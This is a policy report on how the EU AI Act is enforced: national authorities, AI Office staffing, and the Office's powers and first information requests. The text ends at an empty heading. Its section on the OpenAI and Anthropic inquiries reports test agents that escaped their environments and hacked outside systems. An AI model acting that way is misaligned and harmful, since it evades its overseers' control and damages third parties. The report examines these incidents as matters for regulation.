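The AI Act leaves most of its enforcement to the EU's 27 member states. Article 70 gave their governments until 2 August 2025 to choose the authorities responsible. Each country needs at least one market surveillance authority to enforce the rules on AI systems, and a notifying authority to appoint and monitor the organisations that test some high-risk systems before sale. One market surveillance authority must act as the country's single point of contact for the Commission, other governments and the public.

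By the same day, governments also had to send the Commission a first report on these authorities' money and staff, with their own assessment of whether these were adequate. The next report is due on 2 August 2027. Under the article, the reports then go to the AI Board, a committee of national representatives, "for discussion and possible recommendations", but nobody has to publish them.

EU governments face a greater legal risk for failing to appoint a market surveillance authority than for underfunding one. The European Commission has warned that it may start an infringement procedure, which can end in the EU's Court of Justice, against a country without such an authority. It has not explicitly threatened to do so over understaffing.

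### How many countries have named their authorities

Most governments missed the deadline. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that a week beforehand, 21 of the 27 member states had not submitted an implementing law and 13 had not announced which authorities they would use. The other 14 had at least a plan, but the Bulgarian and German governments had not yet endorsed theirs.

| Date | Countries | What the count measures |
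|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 14 | A known plan, official or not |
| March 2026 | 8 | A contact point on the Commission's list |
| June 2026 | 9 | Both kinds of authority designated |
| End of July 2026 | At least 10 | The June count plus Germany |

Marcelin reported the March figure. The June figure comes from a tracker kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The tracker put 12 more countries in a middle group with draft laws, announcements or only one authority. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed no authority. The total may have risen since the summer, because the lower house of Poland's parliament passed its law in June and several other governments had drafts.

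The Commission's list is a poor guide to which countries are ready. In mid-April 2026 it still had eight entries, and three of them (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) were marked as awaiting a final national decision, although Slovenia's law had been in force since November 2025. Denmark was missing, even though its law naming three market surveillance authorities had taken effect on the day of the original deadline.

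*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), a mapping from the Irish research centre ADAPT, also found that the Commission's records lag behind national law. It counted 72 bodies with duties under the Act in September, 41 of them market surveillance authorities, across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The total probably includes some bodies that governments only intended to appoint, since the mapping lists a central enforcer for both Austria and Belgium, and neither had appointed one by June.

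### Announcing, naming and staffing

Announcing an AI regulator takes a government little effort. In September 2025 a Portuguese minister announced that the communications regulator would supervise AI, but nine months later the country had still not identified its notifying authority. Naming an authority in law matters more because it settles who may demand documents and issue fines, though the law can take effect years before anyone hires inspectors.

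**Italy** was the first member state to pass a law implementing the Act, in force since October 2025. The law made the National Cybersecurity Agency the main market surveillance authority and the Agency for Digital Italy the notifying authority, while financial regulators kept responsibility for their own sector. Companies therefore know whom they answer to, but this doesn't determine how many of the cybersecurity agency's staff will work on AI. An agency with an older mission may well prioritize it over AI, as DCWP did with sick leave.

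**Spain** set up a dedicated AI supervisory agency in 2023, before the AI Act was final, but in June 2026 the law allocating powers under the Act was still a draft. According to the law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, the draft would have the agency enforce most of the bans, the transparency rules and the rules for several high-risk categories. Spain has had longer than any other country to recruit specialists, but a company would probably challenge any large fine imposed before parliament passes the law.

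**Ireland** said in September 2025 that it was among the few countries fully ready to enforce, according to Euronews (2025). It had designated 15 existing bodies, but the office meant to coordinate them did not yet exist. A law signed on 21 July 2026 created the office, and nine days later the Law Society of Ireland's *First head of Ireland’s AI Office appointed* (2026) reported the appointment of its first chief executive. The government announced the seven board members on 5 August, three days after the office was due to open. In the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026), the minister listed the office's functions but gave no staff number or budget.

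The Irish office also started without enforcement powers. The law firm Matheson understood that the government intended to make it a market surveillance authority later. The government will have to do so if the office is to be Ireland's contact point, because Article 70 requires the contact point to be a market surveillance authority.

**Germany** has published the most figures on staffing and costs. Its law took effect on 29 July 2026 and made the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms, energy and post, the lead enforcer. *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues, 2026), the parliamentary budget committee's report, estimates that the agency would need 45 posts, 35.2 for the new work and 9.8 for support functions. Staff and overheads would cost about €6.6 million a year. Another €6.5 million a year would pay mainly for IT, a link to the EU's database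 and a scheme in which companies test AI products under supervision. The federal information security office would need 13 more posts, a technical agency serving the security services eight, and the workplace safety institute five.

That makes 71 posts at four agencies, far more than the 12 the Texas attorney general requested. The Bundesnetzagentur's 35 specialists would also run the testing scheme, advise companies, coordinate other regulators and sort complaints. If they each worked 200 days a year and spent half that time on enforcement, they would have about 3,500 days a year for it. At the 60 days per formal case assumed earlier, they could handle 58 cases a year in a country of more than 80 million people.

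Like the Texas estimate, the German one is not an appropriation. The committee expected each ministry to cover the posts and money from its own budget and left the details to later budget rounds. It also estimated that carrying out the law would cost the public sector about €49.4 million a year, of which €33.1 million, or two thirds, would fall on the federal states and municipalities. KI Bundesverband, the German AI industry's association, doubted in its *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026) that every state's data protection authority could find the staff. This supports the association's case for a single regulator for its members, but a staff shortage is also a risk one would expect when 16 states have to hire the same specialists.

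Article 70 of the AI Act also requires authorities to be independent. The German government's draft law, published in the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), made an awkward exception for federal tax offices. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspected a federal tax office of breaking the Act, it could use its powers only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two did not agree within a set time, the ministry would take over the case against its own tax office. Hungary went further and made a government minister its market surveillance authority.

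### One authority or many

According to Cabas Arráiz, two thirds of the 30 countries spread enforcement across existing sector regulators, and about a quarter concentrate it in one main body. These categories are rough. For example, Cabas Arráiz counts Germany as centralised, although German law leaves banks to the financial regulator BaFin, broadcasters to the media authorities and many products to the agencies that already inspect them.

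CMS counts far more, about 2,000 market surveillance authorities. Nearly all of these are the national and regional bodies that already enforce EU product rules, and they become AI supervisors when a product they inspect contains AI. They include a Greek recycling agency and an economic inspectorate in Madeira. The list doesn't show whether any of them prepared for the new job, though CMS takes it as a sign that governments met the August 2025 deadline. Its 38 product categories include crystal glass and textile labels, so many of the 2,000 will probably never open an AI case. Another 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights can demand documents about high-risk systems.

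The best argument for using sector regulators is that they know the industries they supervise. A banking supervisor understands credit scoring and already has access to the banks, and the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) stressed that companies would keep their usual contacts. The difficulty is finding enough AI specialists. If each of Ireland's 15 authorities hired two, the country would need 30. A shared team of eight could serve all 15 authorities at about a quarter of the cost, as long as only a few cases were running at once.

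Ireland and Germany have both chosen a version of this compromise. The Irish office is to give the other authorities central access to technical expertise, and the Bundesnetzagentur has a centre to help other regulators with difficult decisions. National authorities can also ask for help from the EU's scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. But the regulator handling the case has to ask, and DCWP did not consult the technical experts available in another city office when it reviewed employers' bias audits.

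Many authorities will also interpret the same law differently. To address this, the Act lets the Commission or another country object when one country acts against an AI system, and the Commission then decides whether the measure was justified. This procedure is designed for authorities that enforce too aggressively. If an authority never opens a case, there is no measure to object to, and companies would have good reason to prefer that country.

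Spreading authority across several regulators also makes it harder to complain, because a rejected job applicant is unlikely to know which one covers hiring software. Germany made the Bundesnetzagentur the central point for complaints and requires it to forward them to the right authority, and its parliament added rules to make the right authority easier to identify. New York City's 311 line had the same task and sent most of the state auditors' test calls to the wrong place, so the staff who handle complaints will matter as much as the rule.

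Germany also discussed making the federal data protection commissioner a market surveillance authority for high-risk systems. The ministry's draft law did not do so, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 16*, partly to avoid splitting powers between authorities and partly because data protection authorities lacked experience of regulating products. The second reason is fair for medical devices or machinery but weaker for hiring and credit software, where the likely harm is discrimination and the evidence is personal data.

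### The postponement of the high-risk rules

Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Omnibus delayed the rules to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

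The amending law's preamble, published on EUR-Lex, refers to "implementation challenges" and to the need for simple and uniform application. The Commission's case rested on delays to the technical standards that would tell companies how to meet the rules, and to many of the national authorities. Supporters argued that companies should not face obligations before anyone could explain or check them. According to the summary by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Satariano and Kang of the New York Times found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that limits on staff and budgets had hampered enforcement.

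The extra time could help Germany, for example. If the 2027 federal budget pays for the Bundesnetzagentur's posts and each takes nine months to fill, the new staff would start in October 2027, two months before the rules for hiring tools apply. Under the old timetable, they would have started 14 months after the rules took effect.

The authorities will need the time, because the rules will create a lot of paperwork. From December 2027, certain users of high-risk systems must assess the effect on fundamental rights and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The Commission is collecting comments on the template for these assessments until January 2027. If 2,000 German organisations filed one each year and an official spent half a day on each, the reading alone would take five full-time staff. The information would still be valuable, because it will give national authorities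 at least part of a list of the employers using hiring software, which DCWP never had.

The argument against the delay is that it rewarded governments for being late. A country that had appointed no authority by June 2026, ten months after the deadline, gained another 16 months, partly because countries like it were late. People whom software turns down for a job or a loan also wait longer for the Act's protection.

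Governments apparently respond more to the day an authority has to start work than to a deadline for naming one. Most missed the August 2025 deadline, when they only had to name authorities and send Brussels a report. Ireland and Germany both finished their laws in the last two weeks before 2 August 2026, when bans and transparency duties became enforceable and an authority had to be able to enforce them. They did so even though the high-risk rules were about to be postponed and the German parliament had already adapted its bill to the new dates. If this pattern holds, the countries that are furthest behind will mostly prepare in the second half of 2027 and gain little from the postponement. The resource reports due that August will arrive four months before the high-risk rules apply, too late for much hiring.

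The Commission could change this without a new law by starting infringement procedures against the countries with no authority and publishing the resource reports so that national parliaments could compare them.

### National enforcement since August 2026

No national authority appears to have announced a fine under the AI Act since August, or published the number of complaints it has received. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that governments compared their experience of market surveillance and the banned practices at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November, but it gives no case numbers. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and until December 2027 national authorities have only a small part of the Act to enforce. Market surveillance authorities must report to the Commission every year, so the first usable figures may come in 2027. Those figures will mean little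 without staff numbers, because ten complaints are a different workload for an agency with 45 new posts than for one with none.

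## How many people the EU AI Office has, and with what skills

Most national authorities in the EU have published little about their AI staff, but there are several figures for the AI Office, which the Commission set up in 2024. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that it had 145 staff in six teams. The regulation and compliance team, with 34 people, and the AI safety team, with 38, do most of the enforcement. The AI safety team looks at how developers of the most advanced models manage their risks. The Office must also promote AI development in Europe, so many of its staff do no enforcement work.

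| Date | Whole Office | Enforcement teams | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | More than 125 | No figure | Transformer |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 in AI safety | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | 145 | 34 in compliance, 38 in AI safety | Soares |
| July 2026 | No figure | 71 in the two teams together | Politis |
| July 2026 | No figure | 36 in the unit that evaluates frontier models | The Next Web |

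The June figure comes from an answer that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, gave to a member of the European Parliament (MEP). Pisonero Hernández reported the answer in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A few people may have left the safety team before July, or Virkkunen may have counted staff on loan or posts that were about to be filled. The difference is only four people, but that is a tenth of the team.

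Virkkunen also said that most of the safety team had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That expertise is relevant to one of the four risks developers of these models must manage, AI that carries out cyberattacks. The other three are AI that helps people make biological and similar weapons, AI that escapes human control, and AI that manipulates people on a large scale. If half the team were cybersecurity specialists, about 19 people would be left for those risks and for management.

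The Office has grown more slowly than it planned. In September 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, it intended to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought its staff to about 160. Ten months later it was still 15 short of that.

### The posts planned for 2027

News reports disagreed about how many more people the Office was getting and when. McNeil (2026) wrote in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, an Associated Press story from 31 July, that the EU had launched a new team and was expanding the Office by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. Readers could easily have concluded that the 38 would start work when the Office's new powers took effect that Sunday.

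The Commission had not hired anyone for the 38 posts. Soares reported that they were only proposed and depended on the EU's 2027 budget. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the Commission expected about 40 more positions during 2027, spread across the two existing teams. The European Commission's job advertisement, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), also gives a figure of about 40. It set a deadline of 8 September for applications, but the Commission reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment. The 38 and the 40 are almost certainly the same posts, since both were for AI Act enforcement and depended on the same budget.

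The posts are mainly meant for new work. When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, it estimated that the AI Office would need 53 full-time staff to supervise the AI systems the Omnibus would place under its authority. It planned to hire 38 people and reassign 15 existing staff. It considered its current staff sufficient only for the Office's existing tasks. So even if the Commission fills every post, the Office may have fewer people for its older work than before, unless it assigns some of the new staff to that work.

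The Commission originally planned to pay for the extra staff for six months of 2026, but the first of them will arrive in 2027 at the earliest. The Office's exclusive powers over these systems applied from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The delay in staffing does less harm than it might have, because the rules for high-risk systems such as hiring tools do not apply until December 2027.

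The European Parliament gave the 2027 budget its final approval in late November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026). This removed one obstacle but does not settle whether the AI Office got its posts. The European Parliament's *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026) does not list the AI Office among the programmes that received more than the Commission had asked for. That is weak evidence either way, because the posts were part of the Commission's own plans and would not need an increase. The Commission intended to pay for them by moving money within an existing technology programme. Signed contracts in early 2027 would be better evidence.

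### Why recruitment is slow

Pay is the most obvious problem. In 2025 Transformer found AI Office jobs advertised at about $55,000 to $120,000 a year, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said the Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to compete. EU staff do pay little tax, and Michael McNamara, an MEP who worked on the AI Act, said the AI Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector.

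Hiring also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The 2027 recruitment will probably have the same problem. Someone who applied by the September deadline could start about four to 16 months later. Before then, the Commission has to pick them from a database, and they have to pass a computer-based test if they haven't already.

Recruits must be EU citizens, which excludes British, American and Indian specialists even if they already live in Brussels. They also need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a working knowledge of another. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small, and that many of the best people move to the United States or to AI hubs such as London and Paris. Baneth suspected that the Commission also informally tries to balance nationalities, which would narrow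 the choice further.

The new contracts last one year at first, and the Commission can extend them to six years in total. Specialists with permanent jobs elsewhere may be reluctant to accept those terms. If a developer challenges a decision in court and the case takes several years, the official who ran the tests may also have left before the judges rule, which could weaken the Office's case.

The Commission is looking for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals to fill about 40 jobs. The technology jobs alone cover ten specialisms, from computer chips to testing whether a model's safeguards can be broken. If half of the 40 jobs went to technologists, there would be an average of two for each specialism.

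The Office has still hired some strong candidates. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and its safety team attracted people from Google, the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. In autumn 2025, though, two of its most important technical posts, lead scientific adviser and head of the safety unit, were vacant. Politis reported in mid-2026 that the adviser's post had gone to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, about a year and a half after applications closed in December 2024. No report from 2026 names a head of the safety unit, so that post may still be empty.

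### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK found it easier to hire. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, began in 2023 and had about 250 staff by August 2025, around 90 of them technical. Even if all 38 members of the AI Office's safety team were technical, the team would have fewer than half as many technical staff as the institute.

Transformer gives several reasons for this. The institute began with £100 million ($135 million), compared with €46.5 million ($55 million) for the AI Office. The institute can pay more than the usual civil service rates and employ people of nearly any nationality in many technical roles. Its founders also freed it from much of the government's normal bureaucracy. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

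However, the institute does not enforce any law, so it cannot legally compel developers to cooperate, but its staff can spend their time on research and testing. The AI Office also has to answer complaints, write guidance, follow legal procedures and prepare evidence that will hold up in court. It has fewer technical people than the institute and more kinds of work, which makes its shortage look worse.

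The UK's experience suggests that money alone would not fix the Office's hiring problems. The Commission could raise salaries within its rules, but it still could not hire most of the world's AI specialists because they are not EU citizens.

### How many people would be enough

Before the Office opened, Denmark, Finland, Sweden and other countries questioned the Commission's plan to fund it by reshuffling an existing technology budget and asked for reassurance that it would have enough staff, Euronews reported in early 2024. People outside the Commission have since proposed specific staff numbers.

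The think tank Pour Demain recommended **at least 160 staff by 2030** for the supervision of general-purpose AI alone, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). It found the Commission's planned staff and budget inadequate for the work that enforcement would require. Expanding the two teams from 72 people to 160 by the start of 2030 would take about 25 more a year. The whole Office grew by about 20 in the ten months to July 2026, so nearly all of its growth would have to go to these teams.

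In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German MEP, argued that the AI Office should have at least 200 staff in its compliance and safety units alone. He considered these units critical and the Commission's plans far too small. Transformer's account includes no calculation behind the number, so it is better read as a political demand than as an estimate.

On 18 May 2026, Voss and four MEPs from other political groups wrote to the Commission that the Office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. They argued that the Office's duties were growing faster than its staff, and the Commission's own estimate for the Omnibus supports them on this point.

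All of these people want stricter enforcement, so they have some reason to ask for high staff numbers. Still, the extra staff would cost little by EU standards, and recruiting them would be harder than paying them. The Commission's estimates for the Omnibus posts are about €101,000 a year per contract worker. At that rate, adding the 128 people needed to reach Voss's 200 would cost about €13 million a year, less than 0.01% of the EU's 2027 budget.

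The best argument that the Office already has enough staff is that it has very few developers to watch. Soares names eight large companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, in connection with the EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers. Adding the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot makes ten. Some of the ten may have no model in the strictest category, and other developers may have one, so the table also gives the ratio for 15.

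| Staff | People per developer, if there are 10 | If there are 15 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety team in July 2026 (38) | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Both enforcement teams in July 2026 (72) | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Both teams plus the 38 proposed posts (110) | 11.0 | 7.3 |
| Pour Demain's recommendation (160) | 16.0 | 10.7 |
| Voss's recommendation (200) | 20.0 | 13.3 |

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has about one employee for every 116 businesses it licenses, and the AI Office is generously staffed by that standard.

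But the ratio doesn't show how much work each developer creates. With ten developers and four kinds of risk, there are 40 combinations to cover, or about one for each member of the safety team. Developers also keep releasing new models. If each of the ten released three covered models a year, and the 38 people worked 200 days each and spent half that time examining models, they would have about 127 person-days per model, or six people for a month. That is enough to read a safety report closely and repeat some of its tests, but probably not to search thoroughly for dangers that the developer missed.

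The work also comes in bursts, and a serious incident or a contested fine could occupy a dozen people, nearly a third of the safety team, for months. The ratio for both teams overstates their capacity, because the compliance team also handles the bans, the transparency rules and the developers of less powerful models.

The Office can assign more staff to each company by concentrating on a few. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, recommended this to Soares because only about 35 people worked on enforcement. If the safety team dealt with just four developers, it would have nine or ten people for each. But a developer outside the four could then release a dangerous model with hardly anyone checking it.

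### Expertise the Office can borrow

The EU's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts first met around the middle of 2026. It can formally alert the Office to a systemic risk, and the Office can then evaluate the model concerned or appoint panel members to do so. Because the experts are independent of the Commission, they can bring skills that its salaries would not attract.

The panel's experts are not a substitute for full-time staff. If each gave 20 days a year, the panel would supply 1,200 days, the equivalent of six full-time officials. The Office would also have to share that time with national authorities.

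The Office can also pay outside firms and researchers to test models. Christoph warned that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced ones, and that this group is even smaller than the Office's own team. The Office would be competing for them with the UK institute and with the developers themselves. It would still need officials who can decide what to test, notice when a test was badly designed and explain the results to a judge.

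Abate, the lead scientific adviser, can help with this, and so can the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office. Their help is most useful to a team that already knows what to ask.

### Access to the models

One of the Office's main problems in 2026 was getting access to AI models, and more staff would not have solved it. The Next Web reported that the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to access some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking abilities had worried governments. By June, Anthropic had offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. A company that chooses which public body may test its model also has some influence over what the tests cover.

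Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand access to a model, including its source code, and to fine a developer that refuses. The Commission has also promised a blueprint for how public bodies should get access to such models.

Legal power helps more when a developer refuses access than when it offers limited access, such as a version with its safeguards switched on or an account that allows only a few thousand queries. With limited access, evaluators may miss a dangerous ability because they could not test for it properly. Officials would need to know enough to recognise that the access was inadequate, and then spend time arguing for more while the developer moved on to its next model.

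The Office also has to learn of an incident before it can examine it. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". A larger staff would not have found out sooner unless OpenAI or someone inside the company had told them.

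Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the Office does not need permission to test Moonshot's Kimi K3, although running a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes a lot of computing power. If the tests revealed a serious danger, the Office could order Moonshot to withdraw the model but could not recover the copies that people had already downloaded.

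## What the AI Office did in its first four months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to compel developers of general-purpose AI models to cooperate. By 6 December it had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies. It had not announced any model evaluations, orders to change a model, or fines. The Commission was still deciding whether to open its first investigations.

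### From a question to a fine

The AI Act gives the Office four powers over model developers, listed here from mildest to harshest.

| Article | What the Office can do | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information from a developer | Yes, since 24 August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts | None announced |
| 93 | Require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
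| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

A request under Article 91 can cover a model's technical documentation, the summary of its training data and the developer's reports on its risks. Ignoring the first request has little consequence for a company. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can then send another, and the company risks a fine if it does not answer that one.

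The Office can evaluate a model under Article 92 if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Scientific Panel has formally warned of a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) is meant to stop developers from offering only slow or limited access. Its rules took effect on 10 August and let the Office set a deadline and minimum speeds for its connection to the model. The Office can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the means to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators try.

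On paper, the AI Office can demand almost everything an evaluator could want. But officials have to know what speed a test needs before they can demand it, and they may have to hire outside experts. The Commission can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, while other experts usually have to answer an open call. The Commission also checks whether an expert has worked under contract for an AI developer in the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible, but it will shrink an already small pool because developers are among the main customers for this kind of testing.

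Before it demands access or corrective steps, the Office may start a structured dialogue, in which developers explain their tests and safeguards. This dialogue is the statutory version of the informal compliance talks the Office already holds. If a developer offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle a case by agreeing to change their behaviour, without a finding that they broke the law.

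Settlements suit a small staff because they avoid a long court fight. Someone still has to check that the company keeps its commitments, which may require technical work for years. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the company breaks those commitments or gave misleading information.

Under Article 93 the Office "requests" that a developer act, but it can fine one that refuses. In an emergency the Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it has made a preliminary finding that the developer broke the Act. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the Office cannot restrict models and that fines are its strongest power. He is mistaken about Article 93. His other objection, that a restriction might not matter if the model remains available on the internet, is harder to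 answer.

The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory lose 30% of a year's revenue. For larger companies the maximum is 3% of turnover, which Christoph puts at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

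Christoph also gives a lower limit, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for developers that withhold information or access. However, Article 101 lists those failures alongside the others that can be fined up to the full 3%. The higher limit makes much more sense as a deterrent, because a company with a serious violation to hide would do better to refuse access if refusing could cost only a third as much as the violation.

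A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts may see the file. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine, and any step it takes in the investigation interrupts that period.

### The first requests, 24 August

The AI Office sent its first requests three weeks after its powers took effect. Each was titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Before the requests, Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra safety duties.

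*AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported that the Office would probably begin with safety and security, and the Office did ask about both. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Office wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

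The Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its earlier informal questions. This proactive enforcement takes very little work, because an official can see from a developer's website that the summary is missing, much as the Cornell students could see that an employer had posted no bias audit.

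The AI Office can also draw a firmer conclusion from a missing document than the students could, because every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a training summary. The main exception is for models released before August 2025. Developers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring these into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

News reports may have overstated the scale of the safety work. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, reported that the EU had questioned dozens of companies after a series of AI incidents. But Euractiv's figure of more than 30 companies is for the copyright questions. Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the safety questions or say how many there were.

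Virkkunen said some developers did not get a safety request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. That rewards companies for talking early, as responsive regulation recommends. It also means the Office had less formal evidence from the companies it knew best and had to trust what they had told it informally.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries

AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems, in incidents that became public in July 2026. On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them privately before the incidents became public, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. The MEP Brando Benifei complained that he learned of the OpenAI case from a blog, but this may simply mean that the companies didn't tell Parliament. It would have been a serious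 failure if the regulator had found out that way.

The Office still depended on the companies for information. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms in Europe, pointed out that almost everything known about the first incident came from the company responsible for it. Hugging Face, the victim, had detected the intrusion independently, so the Office had at least one other source to question.

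After that, the inquiry moved in small steps:

- **31 July.** The officials said they were in contact with both companies and would see whether they needed to follow up formally.
- **11 September.** Days after reports of another hacking incident involving OpenAI's models, this time against a German website, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that Brussels had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.
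- **9 October.** The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on AI systems escaping human control, according to the European Commission. It also discussed how well people can monitor such systems and what happens if AI improves itself.
- **14 October.** Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.
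- **4 December.** Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January.
- **6 December.** The Commission's public position was that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The first report of formal requests came about eleven weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission was still asking in October whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. It may already have known and wanted the answer on record, since a company can be fined for a false reply to a formal request. If it did not know, it had failed to learn a basic fact from its informal contacts over the summer.

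Euronews called the requests an investigation, but the Commission uses that word only for formal proceedings. The Commission needs to open proceedings only if it wants to impose a fine. It can use its other powers over model developers, including the power to test a model, before then. So the lack of a formal case does not explain why the Office has announced no evaluation of the models involved. It may have run one without announcing it, or it may have decided that it could answer its questions from documents with less effort.

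### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

The two companies could argue that the AI Act did not apply at all. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour, quotes this exemption and reads it as covering everything before the first deployment, including experiments and training.

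**The case for the exemption** is that its plain text covers tests, and both incidents happened during tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that breaks into a real company's servers is certainly acting in the real world, but a company could reasonably argue that an accidental break-in is not such a trial.

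The exemption may not cover models that companies already use internally. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, which could include a model that a developer's staff rely on but no customer can buy. Apollo also treats internal deployment as the end of the exempt period, though it sees some uncertainty about how this works for general-purpose models. Whether a model was exempt would then depend largely on what the company was doing with it at the time. Only the company's own records are likely to show that, so a request for information was a sensible place to start.

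The Digital SME Alliance made a simpler argument about OpenAI. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. MLex's account mentions only unreleased models, but an agent running on one released and one unreleased model would fit both accounts. The Alliance's argument is probably the Commission's best, but it applies to Anthropic only if the models in that case were also on sale.

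Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued from the law's purpose, telling MLex that the Act could not create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent operating in the real world. This might persuade the EU's Court of Justice, which gives weight to a law's purpose, but a developer's lawyers would answer that legislators wrote the exemption deliberately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green MEP who helped negotiate the Act, wanted the Commission to explain its interpretation as soon as possible, and said its plan to judge each incident separately was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act needs changing if the exemption covers these cases.

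The companies might also object that the incidents took place before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine companies under these rules. The duties had already applied for a year by then, and the Commission could answer that weak safeguards are a continuing failure if the company did not fix them before August.

More staff would not settle any of this, but the answer will affect how many staff the Office needs. The earlier estimate of 127 working days per model assumed that the AI safety team had 30 released models a year to examine. If developers test five versions of each and the Act covers all of them, the team will have 150 to examine and about 25 working days for each. If the Office wins the legal argument, it could therefore have duties it cannot carry out thoroughly.

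### Whether four months is slow

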